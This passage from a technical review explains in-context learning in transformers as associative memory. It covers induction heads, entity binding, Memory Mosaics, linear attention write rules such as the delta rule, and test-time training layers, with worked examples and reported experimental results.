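The number of features involves a trade-off. Too few features miss details of the distribution, and too many make the final step hard to learn from a limited number $T$ of training prompts. For smooth distributions the best choice of $D$ grows only as $(\log T)^{1/(a+1)}$, where a larger $a$ means that fewer features capture most of the distribution. The error then shrinks roughly as

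$$\exp\!\big(-c\,(\log T)^{a/(a+1)}\big)$$

for some constant $c$. If $a = 2$, going from a million to a trillion prompts multiplies the exponent by about 1.6, whereas an error that shrank as a power of $T$ would have its exponent doubled. Kawata and Suzuki also proved that no method can improve on the form of this rate, though they proved that limit under slightly different assumptions. The upper bound holds for the network with the lowest training error, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to find. It also restricts the number of documents, which may grow only very slowly with $T$ if the answer depends on the query as well as on the document.

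### Examples with answers attached

Kawata and Suzuki's layer matches one part of a token and returns another. A model needs the same ability for the usual form of in-context learning, where the prompt lists inputs with their answers. *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* (Wu, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples in a prompt as memories that reshape the energy landscape of a modern Hopfield network. Retrieval on the new landscape produces the prediction. The paper connects this process to Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of all candidate rules, weighting each rule by its probability given the examples.

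They work the idea out for linear regression with Gaussian noise. The textbook version of that problem shows what the examples do. Suppose that $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1, and that before seeing any examples $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian prediction for a new input $\tilde x$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i (\tilde x\, x_i)\, y_i}{1 + \sum_i x_i^2} .$$

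The numerator is attention without a softmax. The inputs $x_i$ act as keys, the answers $y_i$ act as values, and the products $\tilde x\, x_i$ are the scores. The examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ lie exactly on the line $y = 2x$, but the prediction for $\tilde x = 3$ is 5 instead of 6. This is because the initial assumption about $w$, which is the part of the answer that comes from training, pulls the estimate towards zero. If the prompt repeats the two examples five times, the prediction rises to 5.8.

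The analysis of one-layer attention also recovers a known bound on how well in-context learning generalises, based on how little the prediction changes when one example changes. In experiments with a simplified language model, Wu and colleagues found that in-context learning worked better when the examples resembled the test case, had accurate answers and came from a familiar setting. In the regression formula, inaccurate answers enter the prediction directly as values, and an unfamiliar setting is one where the initial assumption is wrong. These effects are plausible under almost any theory of in-context learning, so they are weak evidence for this one over the others.

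*In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (2023) gives an earlier explanation of the same behaviour, in which the memories were stored during pretraining. The whole prompt, examples included, is a cue that the network completes from these memories, much as context gates select among fixed memories in the model of Choraria and colleagues. If the examples pair familiar words with familiar labels, memories from either pretraining or the prompt could explain the answer, but only memories from the prompt can return an invented name.

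### Where raw tokens are not enough

All of these models assume that the tokens already lie in a space where a dot product measures the right kind of similarity. Smart and colleagues could use the identity as their key matrix because the noise was equally strong in every direction. If some coordinates were noisier than others, the exponent in the best answer would contain $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \tilde x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and a useful key would have to give the noisier coordinates less weight. Smart and colleagues list uneven noise among the cases still to be studied, along with positional information and networks with several heads or layers. The formula for $\beta$ has a similar gap, since Alemanno notes that learned projections change the scores, so the limits cannot yet be applied to trained transformers.

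Kawata and Suzuki assume the most helpful feature, a tag on each token that identifies its document. Words in a real prompt have no such tag, so the vector for "good" is the same in a film review and in a recipe until the model adds information about the surrounding text.

A memory that stores raw tokens fails even on a short list of translations. Suppose that the prompt is "sea mer bread pain sea" and the model should continue with "mer". The last token matches the earlier "sea", so the memory returns "sea". The word "mer" is also stored, but its key describes only "mer" and does not match the query. For the query to find "mer", an earlier layer has to add to its key the information that the previous word was "sea".

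## Keys and values composed by earlier layers

An attention head in one layer can add this information to the key, and a head in a later layer can then use it. Researchers call the later head an induction head and often use the name for the whole circuit. When a sequence contains "a b" and ends in "a", the circuit predicts "b". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes such circuits as ubiquitous in transformer language models, citing earlier work by Olsson and colleagues. The induction circuit is the clearest known case of a transformer building a memory from its prompt, because one can state exactly which vector each head writes and where.

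### A made-up name, step by step

Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvath, a name that never occurred in training. The tokeniser splits it into "Zor" and "vath". The prompt has a start marker at position 0 and then "Zor vath fed the cat . Zor" at positions 1 to 7. The model should continue with "vath".

Let $e_x$ be the input vector of token $x$, $u_x$ the output vector that raises the score of $x$ as the next token, and $p_t$ a vector that marks position $t$. Position vectors make the circuit easier to follow than the rotary embeddings that many current models use. All of these vectors have length one and are nearly orthogonal to one another, as random vectors in many dimensions are.

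The first layer contains a previous-token head. Its query at position $t$ depends on $p_t$ and matches the key of position $t-1$. Its value and output matrices turn the attended token's vector $e_x$ into a relabelled copy, $r(x)$, which the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$. The copy needs a different direction from $e_x$ so that a later layer can distinguish "this token is Zor" from "the previous token is Zor".

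| Position | Token | Stream before the first layer | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zor | $e_{\text{Zor}} + p_1$ | $r(\text{start})$ |
| 2 | vath | $e_{\text{vath}} + p_2$ | $r(\text{Zor})$ |
| 3 | fed | $e_{\text{fed}} + p_3$ | $r(\text{vath})$ |
| 7 | Zor | $e_{\text{Zor}} + p_7$ | $r(\text{.})$ |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at position 7 comes from $e_{\text{Zor}}$, and its keys come from the relabelled copies. Only position 2 contains $r(\text{Zor})$, so that position scores 1 and the other seven score about 0. At $\beta = 8$, position 2 receives 99.8% of the weight. The value there comes from $e_{\text{vath}}$, which the head's matrices turn into $u_{\text{vath}}$ and add to the stream at position 7. The model then gives "vath" the highest score.

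The memory at position 2 is heteroassociative. An earlier layer composed its key, while its value is almost the raw token.

Without the previous-token head, the query would match position 1 and return "Zor", just as the memory of raw tokens returned "sea" in the translation example. Changing the query matrix can't fix this, because the score depends only on the vectors at positions 7 and 2, and neither encodes that "Zor" is at position 1.

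The start marker also matters because if "Zor" came first, it could attend only to itself. The previous-token head would then write $r(\text{Zor})$ onto "Zor", and the induction head would divide its weight between "Zor" and "vath".

If a prompt contains "Zor vath" three times and "Zor lin" once, four positions have the same key. Their separation is zero, so the head returns a blend of three parts "vath" and one part "lin". The head fails to recall a single pattern, but the blend is a sensible prediction because it matches how often each continuation has occurred.

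### How training builds the circuit

Bietti and colleagues designed a task that requires both the weights and the prompt. They generated sequences of characters from a table of how often one character follows another, estimated from Shakespeare's text. A few trigger characters didn't follow the table. Within a sequence, the same output character always followed a given trigger, but that output character changed from sequence to sequence. A model can store the table in its weights, but it has to get each trigger's output character from the sequence.

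After a partner's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers also changed. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, which suggests that the weights had stored a list of them. With changing triggers, it responded to any repeated character.

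To see what each matrix learned, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network. They froze the token and position vectors and several matrices at random values, and let one matrix per layer, $W_K$, play the part of both the query and the key matrix. Three matrices are then enough to solve the prompt-specific part of the task:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_x e_x\, r(x)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_x u_x \big(W_V^2 e_x\big)^\top .$$

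Each matrix is an outer-product memory. The first pairs every position with the one before it, the second pairs every token with its relabelled copy, and the third pairs the value of a token with its output vector. Training stores in them a procedure for writing and reading pairs, which works for any token included in the sums. They contain no pairs from any particular prompt. A feed-forward matrix stores the table of ordinary character pairs.

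A recall probe measured learning as the fraction of correct answers. For every input vector in one of the ideal sums, the probe multiplies the trained matrix by the vector and checks whether the correct partner scores highest. For $W_K^2$, for example, the input is $r(x)$ and the correct partner is $e_x$.

The matrices formed in the order $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$, $W_K^1$, the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so the second layer returns an average of all the tokens so far. When a trigger appears a second time, its partner is always in that average, while any other character is there only by chance. This gives $W_O^2$ a weak but consistent signal. Once $W_O^2$ can translate a retrieved token into a prediction, putting more weight on the right position lowers the loss, and the key matrices begin to learn. When Bietti and colleagues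 froze $W_O^2$, training the key matrices achieved nothing.

The previous-token head learned the early positions much faster than the later ones, probably because finding the first occurrence of each trigger is enough, and that occurrence usually comes early in the sequence.

The residual stream holds several vectors at once, so each matrix must also learn to filter out most of its input. Gradient descent achieves this by averaging. Suppose a matrix has to identify a token $y$ from $e_y + p_t$, where the position $t$ is random. The gradient for output $y$ depends on the average input paired with $y$. That average contains all of $e_y$ but only a small part of each position vector, so after one idealised step the matrix responds to the token and hardly to the position. Bietti and colleagues used this idea to prove, for a simplified network with unlimited data, that three gradient steps can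 build the circuit when the matrices are trained one at a time in the order above.

A model trained on partners that followed the ordinary character statistics was less accurate with unusual partners, while a model trained on uniformly drawn partners handled both common and unusual ones. Having fewer or rarer triggers slowed learning. These results come from two-layer networks with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 65 characters.

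### Copying from the prompt or recognising the source

A previous-token head does not always lead to an induction head. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that were each generated from one of $K$ fixed random tables of the probabilities of moving between ten states. A model can predict the next state by counting what happened earlier in the sequence, which also works for new tables. Or it can identify which of the $K$ tables produced the sequence and use a copy stored in its weights. Identification requires a shorter sequence but fails on new tables.

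Each method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four phases:

| Phase | Statistics used | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | single states | the sequence |
| M1 | single states | a table in the weights |
| G2 | neighbouring pairs | the sequence |
| M2 | neighbouring pairs | a table in the weights |

Every network began in G1. Networks trained on few tables moved to M1 and then gradually to M2. Those trained on many tables jumped abruptly to G2, the phase that generalises best, and stayed there. For intermediate values of $K$, networks entered G2 and later drifted into M2, which Gibson and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They attribute the lower boundary of this intermediate range to a race between the circuits during training, and the upper boundary to a limit on how many tables the network can encode.

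They traced the circuits by replacing the vector on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed. In both G2 and M2, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. In G2, the second layer is an induction head that retrieves the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In M2, the second layer attends widely over the sequence and pools the pair information into a vector that identifies the table. The next feed-forward layer uses that vector to produce the memorised probabilities.

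A layer can therefore compose keys and values from the prompt even when the answer comes from the weights. Determining whether an answer comes from the prompt or the weights requires testing the network on sequences whose rule was absent from its training data. In these experiments, the diversity of the training data determined which circuit formed.

### Building the key without an attention layer

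The previous-token head does such a simple job that a fixed formula can replace it. Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, used a prompt of object-label pairs that ends with an object whose label is missing. In their one-layer model, every position up to the missing label has the same vector as key and query, and the token itself as its value:

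$$k_i = q_i = \frac{a\,x_{i-1} + x_i}{a+1}, \qquad v_i = x_i .$$

The missing label is a zero vector, so the last query contains only the final object $o$, multiplied by $a/(a+1)$. The key of the earlier label that followed $o$ also contains $o$ multiplied by $a/(a+1)$, so that label's score is $a^2/(a+1)^2$. The earlier occurrence of $o$ itself scores $a/(a+1)^2$. The label therefore scores higher only if $a$ is greater than 1, and at $a = 2$ the scores are 4/9 and 2/9. Burns and colleagues tested the model with objects that varied slightly between appearances, and it was almost perfect from $a = 1.5$ upwards when it took the single best match. They regard this as autoassociative retrieval, in which the object and its label form one stored pattern and the missing label is the damaged part.

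The model's values are the inputs themselves, but removing the value matrices from a trained transformer lowered performance and made training unstable. Burns and colleagues instead added a value stream, in which the second layer's values include those of the first:

$$V_2 = W_V^{(2)} X + V_1 .$$

A two-layer transformer with this change reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs in about 24% fewer training steps. Adding the queries of the first layer to those of the second helped somewhat less, and adding the keys made no significant difference. One possible explanation, consistent with the training order in *Birth of a Transformer*, is that the value stream gives the second layer usable values sooner, and its keys can be learned only once those values are available. Burns and colleagues did not test this.

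In language models with 8 million parameters, the validation loss barely changed (1.55 against 1.56). But on four short sentences that required the model to name the recipient of an object, the average probability of the correct name rose from 7% to 41%, with large differences between training runs. At one billion parameters, the training loss was the same. The model with the value stream was clearly better at a harder version of the name test and slightly better on two of four standard benchmarks. Only one model of each type was trained at this size, so chance could account for part of the difference.

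### Keys from the past, values from the next token

*Memory Mosaics* (Zhang, Nolte and colleagues, 2025) builds an architecture on a related idea, replacing each attention head with a memory unit whose key summarises recent tokens and whose value may include the next token. In the Zorvath prompt, the key at position 1 represents "Zor" and the value at the same position represents "vath", so the second "Zor" matches that key and retrieves "vath". One layer is enough because the memory unit moves the successor back into the value, whereas an induction head needs an earlier layer to move the predecessor forward into the key. The unit stores each pair only after the next token has arrived, so that predictions don't use future tokens.

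The key is a decaying average of linear projections of past tokens, scaled to length one:

$$\bar k_T = W_\varphi x_T + \lambda\, \bar k_{T-1}, \qquad k_T = \frac{\bar k_T}{\lVert \bar k_T\rVert} .$$

The same vector serves as the query, and the network has no position encoding. Training determines how the units compute keys and values, but the pairs come from each input.

Zhang and colleagues used a network with 54 parameters to show how training divides a prediction task between units. The network had to predict the positions of three moons with different orbital periods. A single memory unit that stores all three positions together can predict accurately only after the entire arrangement has repeated, which takes 140 days for periods of 4, 5 and 7 days. Three units that each store one moon's position need only 7 days, the longest period.

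Each version has three 3-by-3 matrices of complex numbers, or 54 real parameters. The training procedure did not explicitly require the network to separate the moons, but the loss adds up the errors at every position, so a network that predicts well after a short context has a lower total loss. The version with three units learned to assign one moon to each unit. It worked for periods that did not occur in training and predicted accurately for arrangements of the moons that it had never seen together. Zhang and colleagues call this predictive disentanglement. They conjecture that something similar happens in standard transformers, but the experiment tests only their own architecture.

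On simple children's stories, Memory Mosaics had a slightly lower loss than a matched transformer when both had few layers, but the difference disappeared in deeper networks. When models trained on the stories predicted Simple English Wikipedia articles, which are unlike the training data, the Memory Mosaic was clearly ahead after about 50 tokens of context, and the transformer stopped improving after 100 to 150. Memory Mosaics also outperformed all earlier architectures on a benchmark that requires models to learn a new artificial language from each prompt.

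Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, trained a version with 9.9 billion parameters on one trillion tokens and compared it with a transformer of 8.8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Both averaged 52.2% over 19 standard language benchmarks. The difference appeared in tasks that depend on the prompt. When the prompt contained many unrelated documents and a question about one of them, the results were as follows:

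| Length of the task (tokens) | Transformer | Memory Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| 8,000 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| 16,000 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| 32,000 | 41.1 | 53.4 |

A transformer trained on eight trillion tokens scored 46.9 at the longest length, still below the Memory Mosaic. In classification tasks with examples in the prompt, the Memory Mosaic was ahead by more than ten percentage points in some cases. The extra training data closed the gap when labels were meaningful words such as "happy", but not when they were arbitrary names such as "class 1". Like invented names, arbitrary labels have to come from the prompt, so they test in-context memory better.

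Zhang and Bottou also removed the memory for distant tokens from the trained model. Its average on 13 of the 19 standard benchmarks fell only from 56.8% to 56.6%, but it performed poorly on the other six. Most of these benchmarks therefore measure associations in the weights, which explains why the two architectures scored the same on them.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of building keys from recent history, because the large model also has separate memories for near and distant tokens, a gate that controls how much each token contributes to a key, and a $\beta$ that grows with the number of stored pairs. Giving a transformer the separate memories did not reproduce the gain, but Zhang and Bottou did not report testing every change separately.

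### Binding names to facts

An induction head relies on two tokens being next to each other. That is not enough when one sentence says that Alice lives in the capital of France and another, worded the same way, says that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The words next to each country don't identify who lives there, so to answer a question about Bob, the model needs some other link between his name and "Thailand". Researchers call this the binding problem.

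Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models solve it by adding a shared label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Pair number $k$ has the vectors

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where the first terms represent the entity (Alice) and the attribute (France), and the second terms depend only on the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label matches Bob's.

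They tested this by editing the model's activations. They estimated the difference between the labels of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 prompts, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. LLaMA-30B then gave each person the other's city, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels of the names had the same effect, and swapping both sets of labels restored the accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead made no difference. Moving the vectors to different positions also changed little, so the models matched labels rather than locations.

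The labels are partly independent of the task. Feng and Steinhardt took label differences from prompts about coloured shapes and used them in prompts with three people and their capitals. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. The model mixed up labels that lay close together but not distant ones. The retrieval theorems, which require separation, would predict this if the labels form part of the keys.

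The experiments show what the activations contain, but Feng and Steinhardt deliberately did not study how earlier layers construct the labels. They also found that models solved one question-answering task by a different method, so models do not always use binding IDs.

An attention head can match a query to a key by label only if the label appears in both. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find it in queries and keys. They compare a query with two keys that differ only in whether a chosen feature matches. They average the outer products of query and key for each case, then subtract one average from the other to find the directions that carry the feature. In a small trained head, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. They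 also used the method to find low-dimensional binding features in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

In long lists, models need more than a label for each pair's place. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and used lists of up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves pie". They copied the final token's vector from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. Place in the list determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups.

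The models made up for this with two other mechanisms. The first finds the answer by the word it is bound to, much as an induction head does. If the prompt contains "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include "Tim", so the model can find "tea" when asked what Tim loves. But causal masking prevents the vector for "Tim" from including "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to work out which name it needs and then retrieve that name with the second mechanism, a direct pointer. A model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the next-token distribution with 95% agreement.

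If each entity has several attributes, the labels have to distinguish the attributes as well. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) moved the activation of an attribute, such as "Berlin", through a small subspace, and the predicted attribute switched at the boundaries between cells. Each cell corresponded to one entity and one relation.

Prompts can also change a pair after stating it. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and a later sentence swaps the contents. Causal masking keeps the keys and values of the first sentence fixed, but a model could still write a complete new list at the swap sentence. They found that the four models they studied instead keep the original pairs and apply the swap when the question arrives. The models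 redirect the query for box R to the label of box S, then retrieve "sock" from its original position.

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Some heads write information that later heads use as values, and others write information that shapes later queries. To separate addresses from contents, Oh and Demberg copied only the attention pattern of one group of heads from another prompt. The score of the object stored at the new address rose by 6.79, while the score of an object that appeared only in the other prompt rose by 0.26. The group therefore selects the address to read from, not the content to return. The binding label was clear in both queries and keys in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

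These studies examine much larger models than the work on training does, but only after the models have been trained. No one has traced, matrix by matrix, how binding labels form during training, as Bietti and colleagues did for the induction head in a two-layer network.

### No shared energy for writing and reading

Each head of the induction circuit could descend an energy of its own. For fixed keys, the condition was that the matrix $U$, which determines what a head writes, equals the matrix $D$, which determines what it matches. The trained induction head does not satisfy this, because it matches $e_{\text{Zor}}$ but writes $u_{\text{vath}}$. A different matrix does:

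$$D = U = \sum_x \big( e_x\, r(x)^\top + u_x\, e_x^\top \big).$$

The matrix maps the stream at position 2 to $e_{\text{Zor}} + u_{\text{vath}}$, the whole pair. The query at position 7 already contains the first half, so position 2 scores 1, and the head adds both halves to the stream at position 7. This is the pattern completion of Burns and colleagues, written as an energy step. A similar matrix works for the previous-token head.

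The difficulty comes from combining the two layers. The induction head's energy for the query at position 7 is

$$E_{\text{read}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_j e^{\beta\, x_7^\top D x_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ after the previous-token head has written to it. If one energy covered both layers, the stored vector $x_2$ would have to move downhill as well as the query. Its direction would be

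$$-\frac{\partial E_{\text{read}}}{\partial x_2} = a_{72}\, D^\top x_7 \approx a_{72}\, r(\text{Zor}),$$

where $a_{72}$ is the share of attention that position 7 gives to position 2. Reading a key would therefore strengthen it, as the second sum does in the Energy Transformer. An ordinary transformer has no such step, and its first layer has already finished before the second begins.

In the Zorvath example, writing the relabelled copies lowers the reading energy $E_{\text{read}}$ from about $-0.26$ to $-1.00$ at $\beta = 8$. But the first layer's update doesn't guarantee a decrease. The head writes $r(\text{Zor})$ at position 2 whether or not "Zor" occurs again, and the same step would raise the energy if the written vector pointed away from a later query.

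Krotov's *Hierarchical Associative Memory* (2021) applies the Lagrangian recipe to a stack of layers, giving them all one shared energy. However, every connection in that network works in both directions, so higher layers also change lower ones. In the induction circuit, this feedback would run from the attending token back to the earlier token it attends to.

NRGPT comes closer. It gives each token its own energy and runs one block repeatedly. With suitable matrices, the block could in principle copy the previous token in one step and retrieve its successor in the next. But the last token's energy is only guaranteed to fall once all earlier tokens have settled, and by then the keys are already written. No known energy function is guaranteed to fall both while the keys are being written and while they are being read.

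## Rules for writing new memories during inference

An ordinary transformer appends each new key-value pair to its cache, whatever the key contains, and never changes it. Other architectures keep a memory of fixed size and revise it with every token. Their write rule determines which patterns a later query can find.

The rules differ in how they handle conflicting information. Suppose a text states that box R contains a rabbit and later that it contains a sock. Let both statements produce the same unit-length key $k$, with the value $A$ for the rabbit and $B$ for the sock. A question about box R then produces a query equal to $k$.

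### Appending and adding

Appending makes two lists longer:

$$K_t = [K_{t-1},\, k_t], \qquad V_t = [V_{t-1},\, v_t].$$

After both statements the cache holds $(k, A)$ and $(k, B)$. Identical keys get identical scores, so the softmax gives each pair half the weight at any $\beta$, and the head returns $\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)$. Real prompts rarely produce identical keys, because token vectors also carry information about position and context. If the later key scores just 0.3 higher at $\beta = 8$, $B$ receives 92% of the weight. The read step therefore has to resolve the conflict. When boxes swapped contents, the models that Oh and Demberg studied did this by keeping the original pairs and redirecting the query.

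Without the softmax, a model does not need the lists. The order of multiplication can then change,

$$V(K^\top q) = (VK^\top)\,q,$$

and the product $VK^\top$ is a sum of outer products. The model can keep this one matrix, $S$, and add to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

This is linear attention in its recurrent form, and its memory stays the same size however long the text is. The conflict leaves $(A+B)k^\top$ in the matrix, so the query returns $A+B$. Some versions divide by the sum of the scores, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)$, as with the softmax. But the matrix loses information that the cache keeps, because it would be the same if the sock had come first or if a single statement had supplied the value $A+B$.

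The update is a Hebbian rule, like Hopfield's, except that the key and value differ. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a system that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and 1992, in which a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, computes changes to the weights of a fast network as the input arrives. Earlier outer-product memories associated patterns that someone had supplied, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learned by gradient descent which keys and values to produce, as a transformer does when it learns its key and value matrices.

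A matrix that only receives additions tends to grow. Schlag and colleagues trained a linear transformer on Wikipedia articles and carried its memory from one segment to the next. The model's perplexity rose above 260, compared with 33 for a similar model that reset its memory for each segment.

A common remedy is to shrink the old memory before each write:

$$S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

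If the two statements are consecutive writes, the query now returns $\lambda A + B$, which favours the newer value. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that several recent architectures differ mainly in how they choose $\lambda$. RetNet uses a constant, Mamba2 computes a single number from the input, and Gated Linear Attention computes a separate number for each row of the matrix. The factor shrinks all the memory it applies to, whether or not the new pair contradicts it. At a constant $\lambda = 0.9$, a value written 10 tokens ago has 35% of its original strength and one written 50 tokens ago has 0.5%.

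### Correcting what the memory already holds

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, first reads the value that the memory currently returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

Schlag and colleagues built this rule into a linear transformer to make the Delta Network, or DeltaNet. In the example, the first write stores $Ak^\top$. At the second write, the memory returns $A$ for the key $k$, so the rule adds $\eta(B-A)k^\top$, and the query then returns $(1-\eta)A + \eta B$. The sock replaces the rabbit completely when $\eta = 1$, and the new statement has no effect when $\eta = 0$. The model computes $\eta_t$ from the current token's vector, so it can learn during training when to overwrite.

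Overwriting with the delta rule can damage older pairs whose keys are similar to the new one. Suppose the sock is in box S instead, and the key for box S has a dot product of 0.6 with the key for box R. At $\eta = 1$ the memory then returns exactly $B$ for box S, but $0.64A + 0.6B$ for box R. Plain addition would give $A + 0.6B$ for box R, in which the rabbit stands out more clearly.

In a test by Schlag and colleagues, each sequence contained 40 pairs but only 20 distinct keys, and the model had to return the latest value for a key. Addition failed and the delta rule did best. On Wikipedia text, a model of about 90 million parameters had a perplexity of 33.0 with addition and 31.5 with the delta rule, compared with 29.6 for a transformer with softmax attention. When the memory carried over between segments, addition broke down, but the delta rule reached 29.4. A Transformer-XL, which caches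 vectors from earlier segments, reached 30.1 with about eight times as much memory as the delta-rule model and 25.5 with 48 times as much. The delta rule reduced speed by only about 5%.

*Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) measured the conflict directly with a task in which each key appeared twice with different values and the model had to return the later one. The models trained on at most 32 keys and were tested on up to 384. The last three rows of the table differ only in the write rule. All three use a linear attention that scores matches by squared dot products.

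| Memory | 64 keys | 128 keys | 256 keys | 384 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no position encoding | 51.3% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| Softmax, rotary position encoding | 99.8% | 89.0% | 40.3% | 16.0% |
| Fixed size, adding | 52.1% | 50.9% | 49.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed size, adding with decay | 99.1% | 66.2% | 19.3% | 7.4% |
| Fixed size, delta rule | 100% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

Appending without positions and plain addition both score about 50%, as expected from an even blend of two values. Rotary encoding and decay help because they mark the order of the writes, but both fail on sequences much longer than those in training. The delta rule depends only on what the memory holds at that key, not on elapsed time. Ghriss and Chakraborty point out that the latest value was always the right answer in this test. In general text, the earlier association may still be correct, and a model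 that has learned to prefer recent ones can choose wrongly.

They also trained language models with 340 million parameters and hid a random 128-bit identifier in about 1,000 tokens of other text. Softmax attention recovered it in 95.6% of cases, and the squared-score memory did so in 75.8% with addition and 90.8% with the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with decay but compares keys by plain dot products and has a much smaller memory, recovered it in 0.4%. At 2,000 tokens the delta rule's rate fell to 58.4%, while softmax attention stayed at 93.0%. Training took 54 GPU-hours with the delta rule and 22 with addition. A good write rule does not compensate for a memory that cannot separate keys, which helps explain why designers also combine the two kinds of memory. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025), for example, pairs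 a growing key-value cache with a fixed-size matrix that follows the delta rule.

### Training a small network while reading

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$, so each write is a small training step with the key as the input and the value as the target. In test-time training layers, the memory can be a small neural network $f$ instead of a matrix, and its weights change during inference. For each token or group of tokens, the layer takes a gradient step on $\lVert f(k) - v\rVert^2$. To read, it passes the query through the updated network.

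The same arithmetic describes ordinary training. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues about linear layers trained by gradient descent. The output of such a layer equals the output of its starting weights plus that of a linear key-value memory, whose keys are all the layer's training inputs and whose values are the corresponding error signals. On this view, parametric and in-context memory differ in timescale, since gradient descent can write both.

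*Titans* (2025) describes a well-known design of this kind. Its memory $M$ is a network with one or more layers, and the update adds momentum and forgetting to the gradient step:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + U_t, \qquad U_t = \mu_t U_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}), \qquad \ell(M) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2 .$$

The model computes the forgetting rate $\alpha_t$, the momentum $\mu_t$ and the step size $\theta_t$ from the input. The gradient measures surprise. If the memory already returns $v_t$ for $k_t$, the gradient is zero and the token adds nothing new. In the example, repeating that box R contains a sock would cause no new write.

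Momentum is meant to keep the memory from missing what follows a surprising moment, when the gradient can become very small. The example suggests that it instead keeps strengthening pairs already written and does not enlarge the updates for the tokens that follow. With a one-layer memory, $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ (which matches the delta rule at $\eta = 1$), a constant momentum of 0.5 and no forgetting, the query returns $0.5A + B$ after the second statement, because half of the first update is added again at that step. If the following tokens have unrelated keys, the answer becomes $0.25A + 1.5B$ after one more token and approaches $2B$. Momentum also delays the overwrite, unless the model sets $\mu_t$ to zero when the subject changes.

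#### The price of parallel updates

Updating a network token by token is slow, so Titans splits the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start. If both statements about box R fall into one chunk, neither correction accounts for the other. Starting from an empty memory, the updates are $Ak^\top$ and $Bk^\top$, and the query returns $A+B$. The delta rule therefore reduces to addition within a chunk. If one chunk covered the whole text, the one-layer memory would be linear attention.

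*Decision Titan* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between quality and efficiency, and cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that this trade-off matters only when the order within a chunk matters. They treated each chunk as an unordered set and used chunks of up to a million tokens for video. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet's matrix memory can avoid the trade-off because it has an exact parallel algorithm.

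A deeper network raises another question, which is whether its inner steps really memorise pairs. Consider only the last layer of such a memory, and let $h(k)$ be the vector that the layers below produce for a key. One gradient step changes the answer to a query $q$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(v - f(k)\big)\;h(k)\cdot h(q).$$

This is attention without a softmax, in which $h$ supplies the keys and queries and the prediction error supplies the value. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) recasts this whole family as linear attention, in contrast to the common reading of it as storage and retrieval. The common reading encourages designers to add capacity or inner steps to memorise pairs more faithfully.

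#### What the results show

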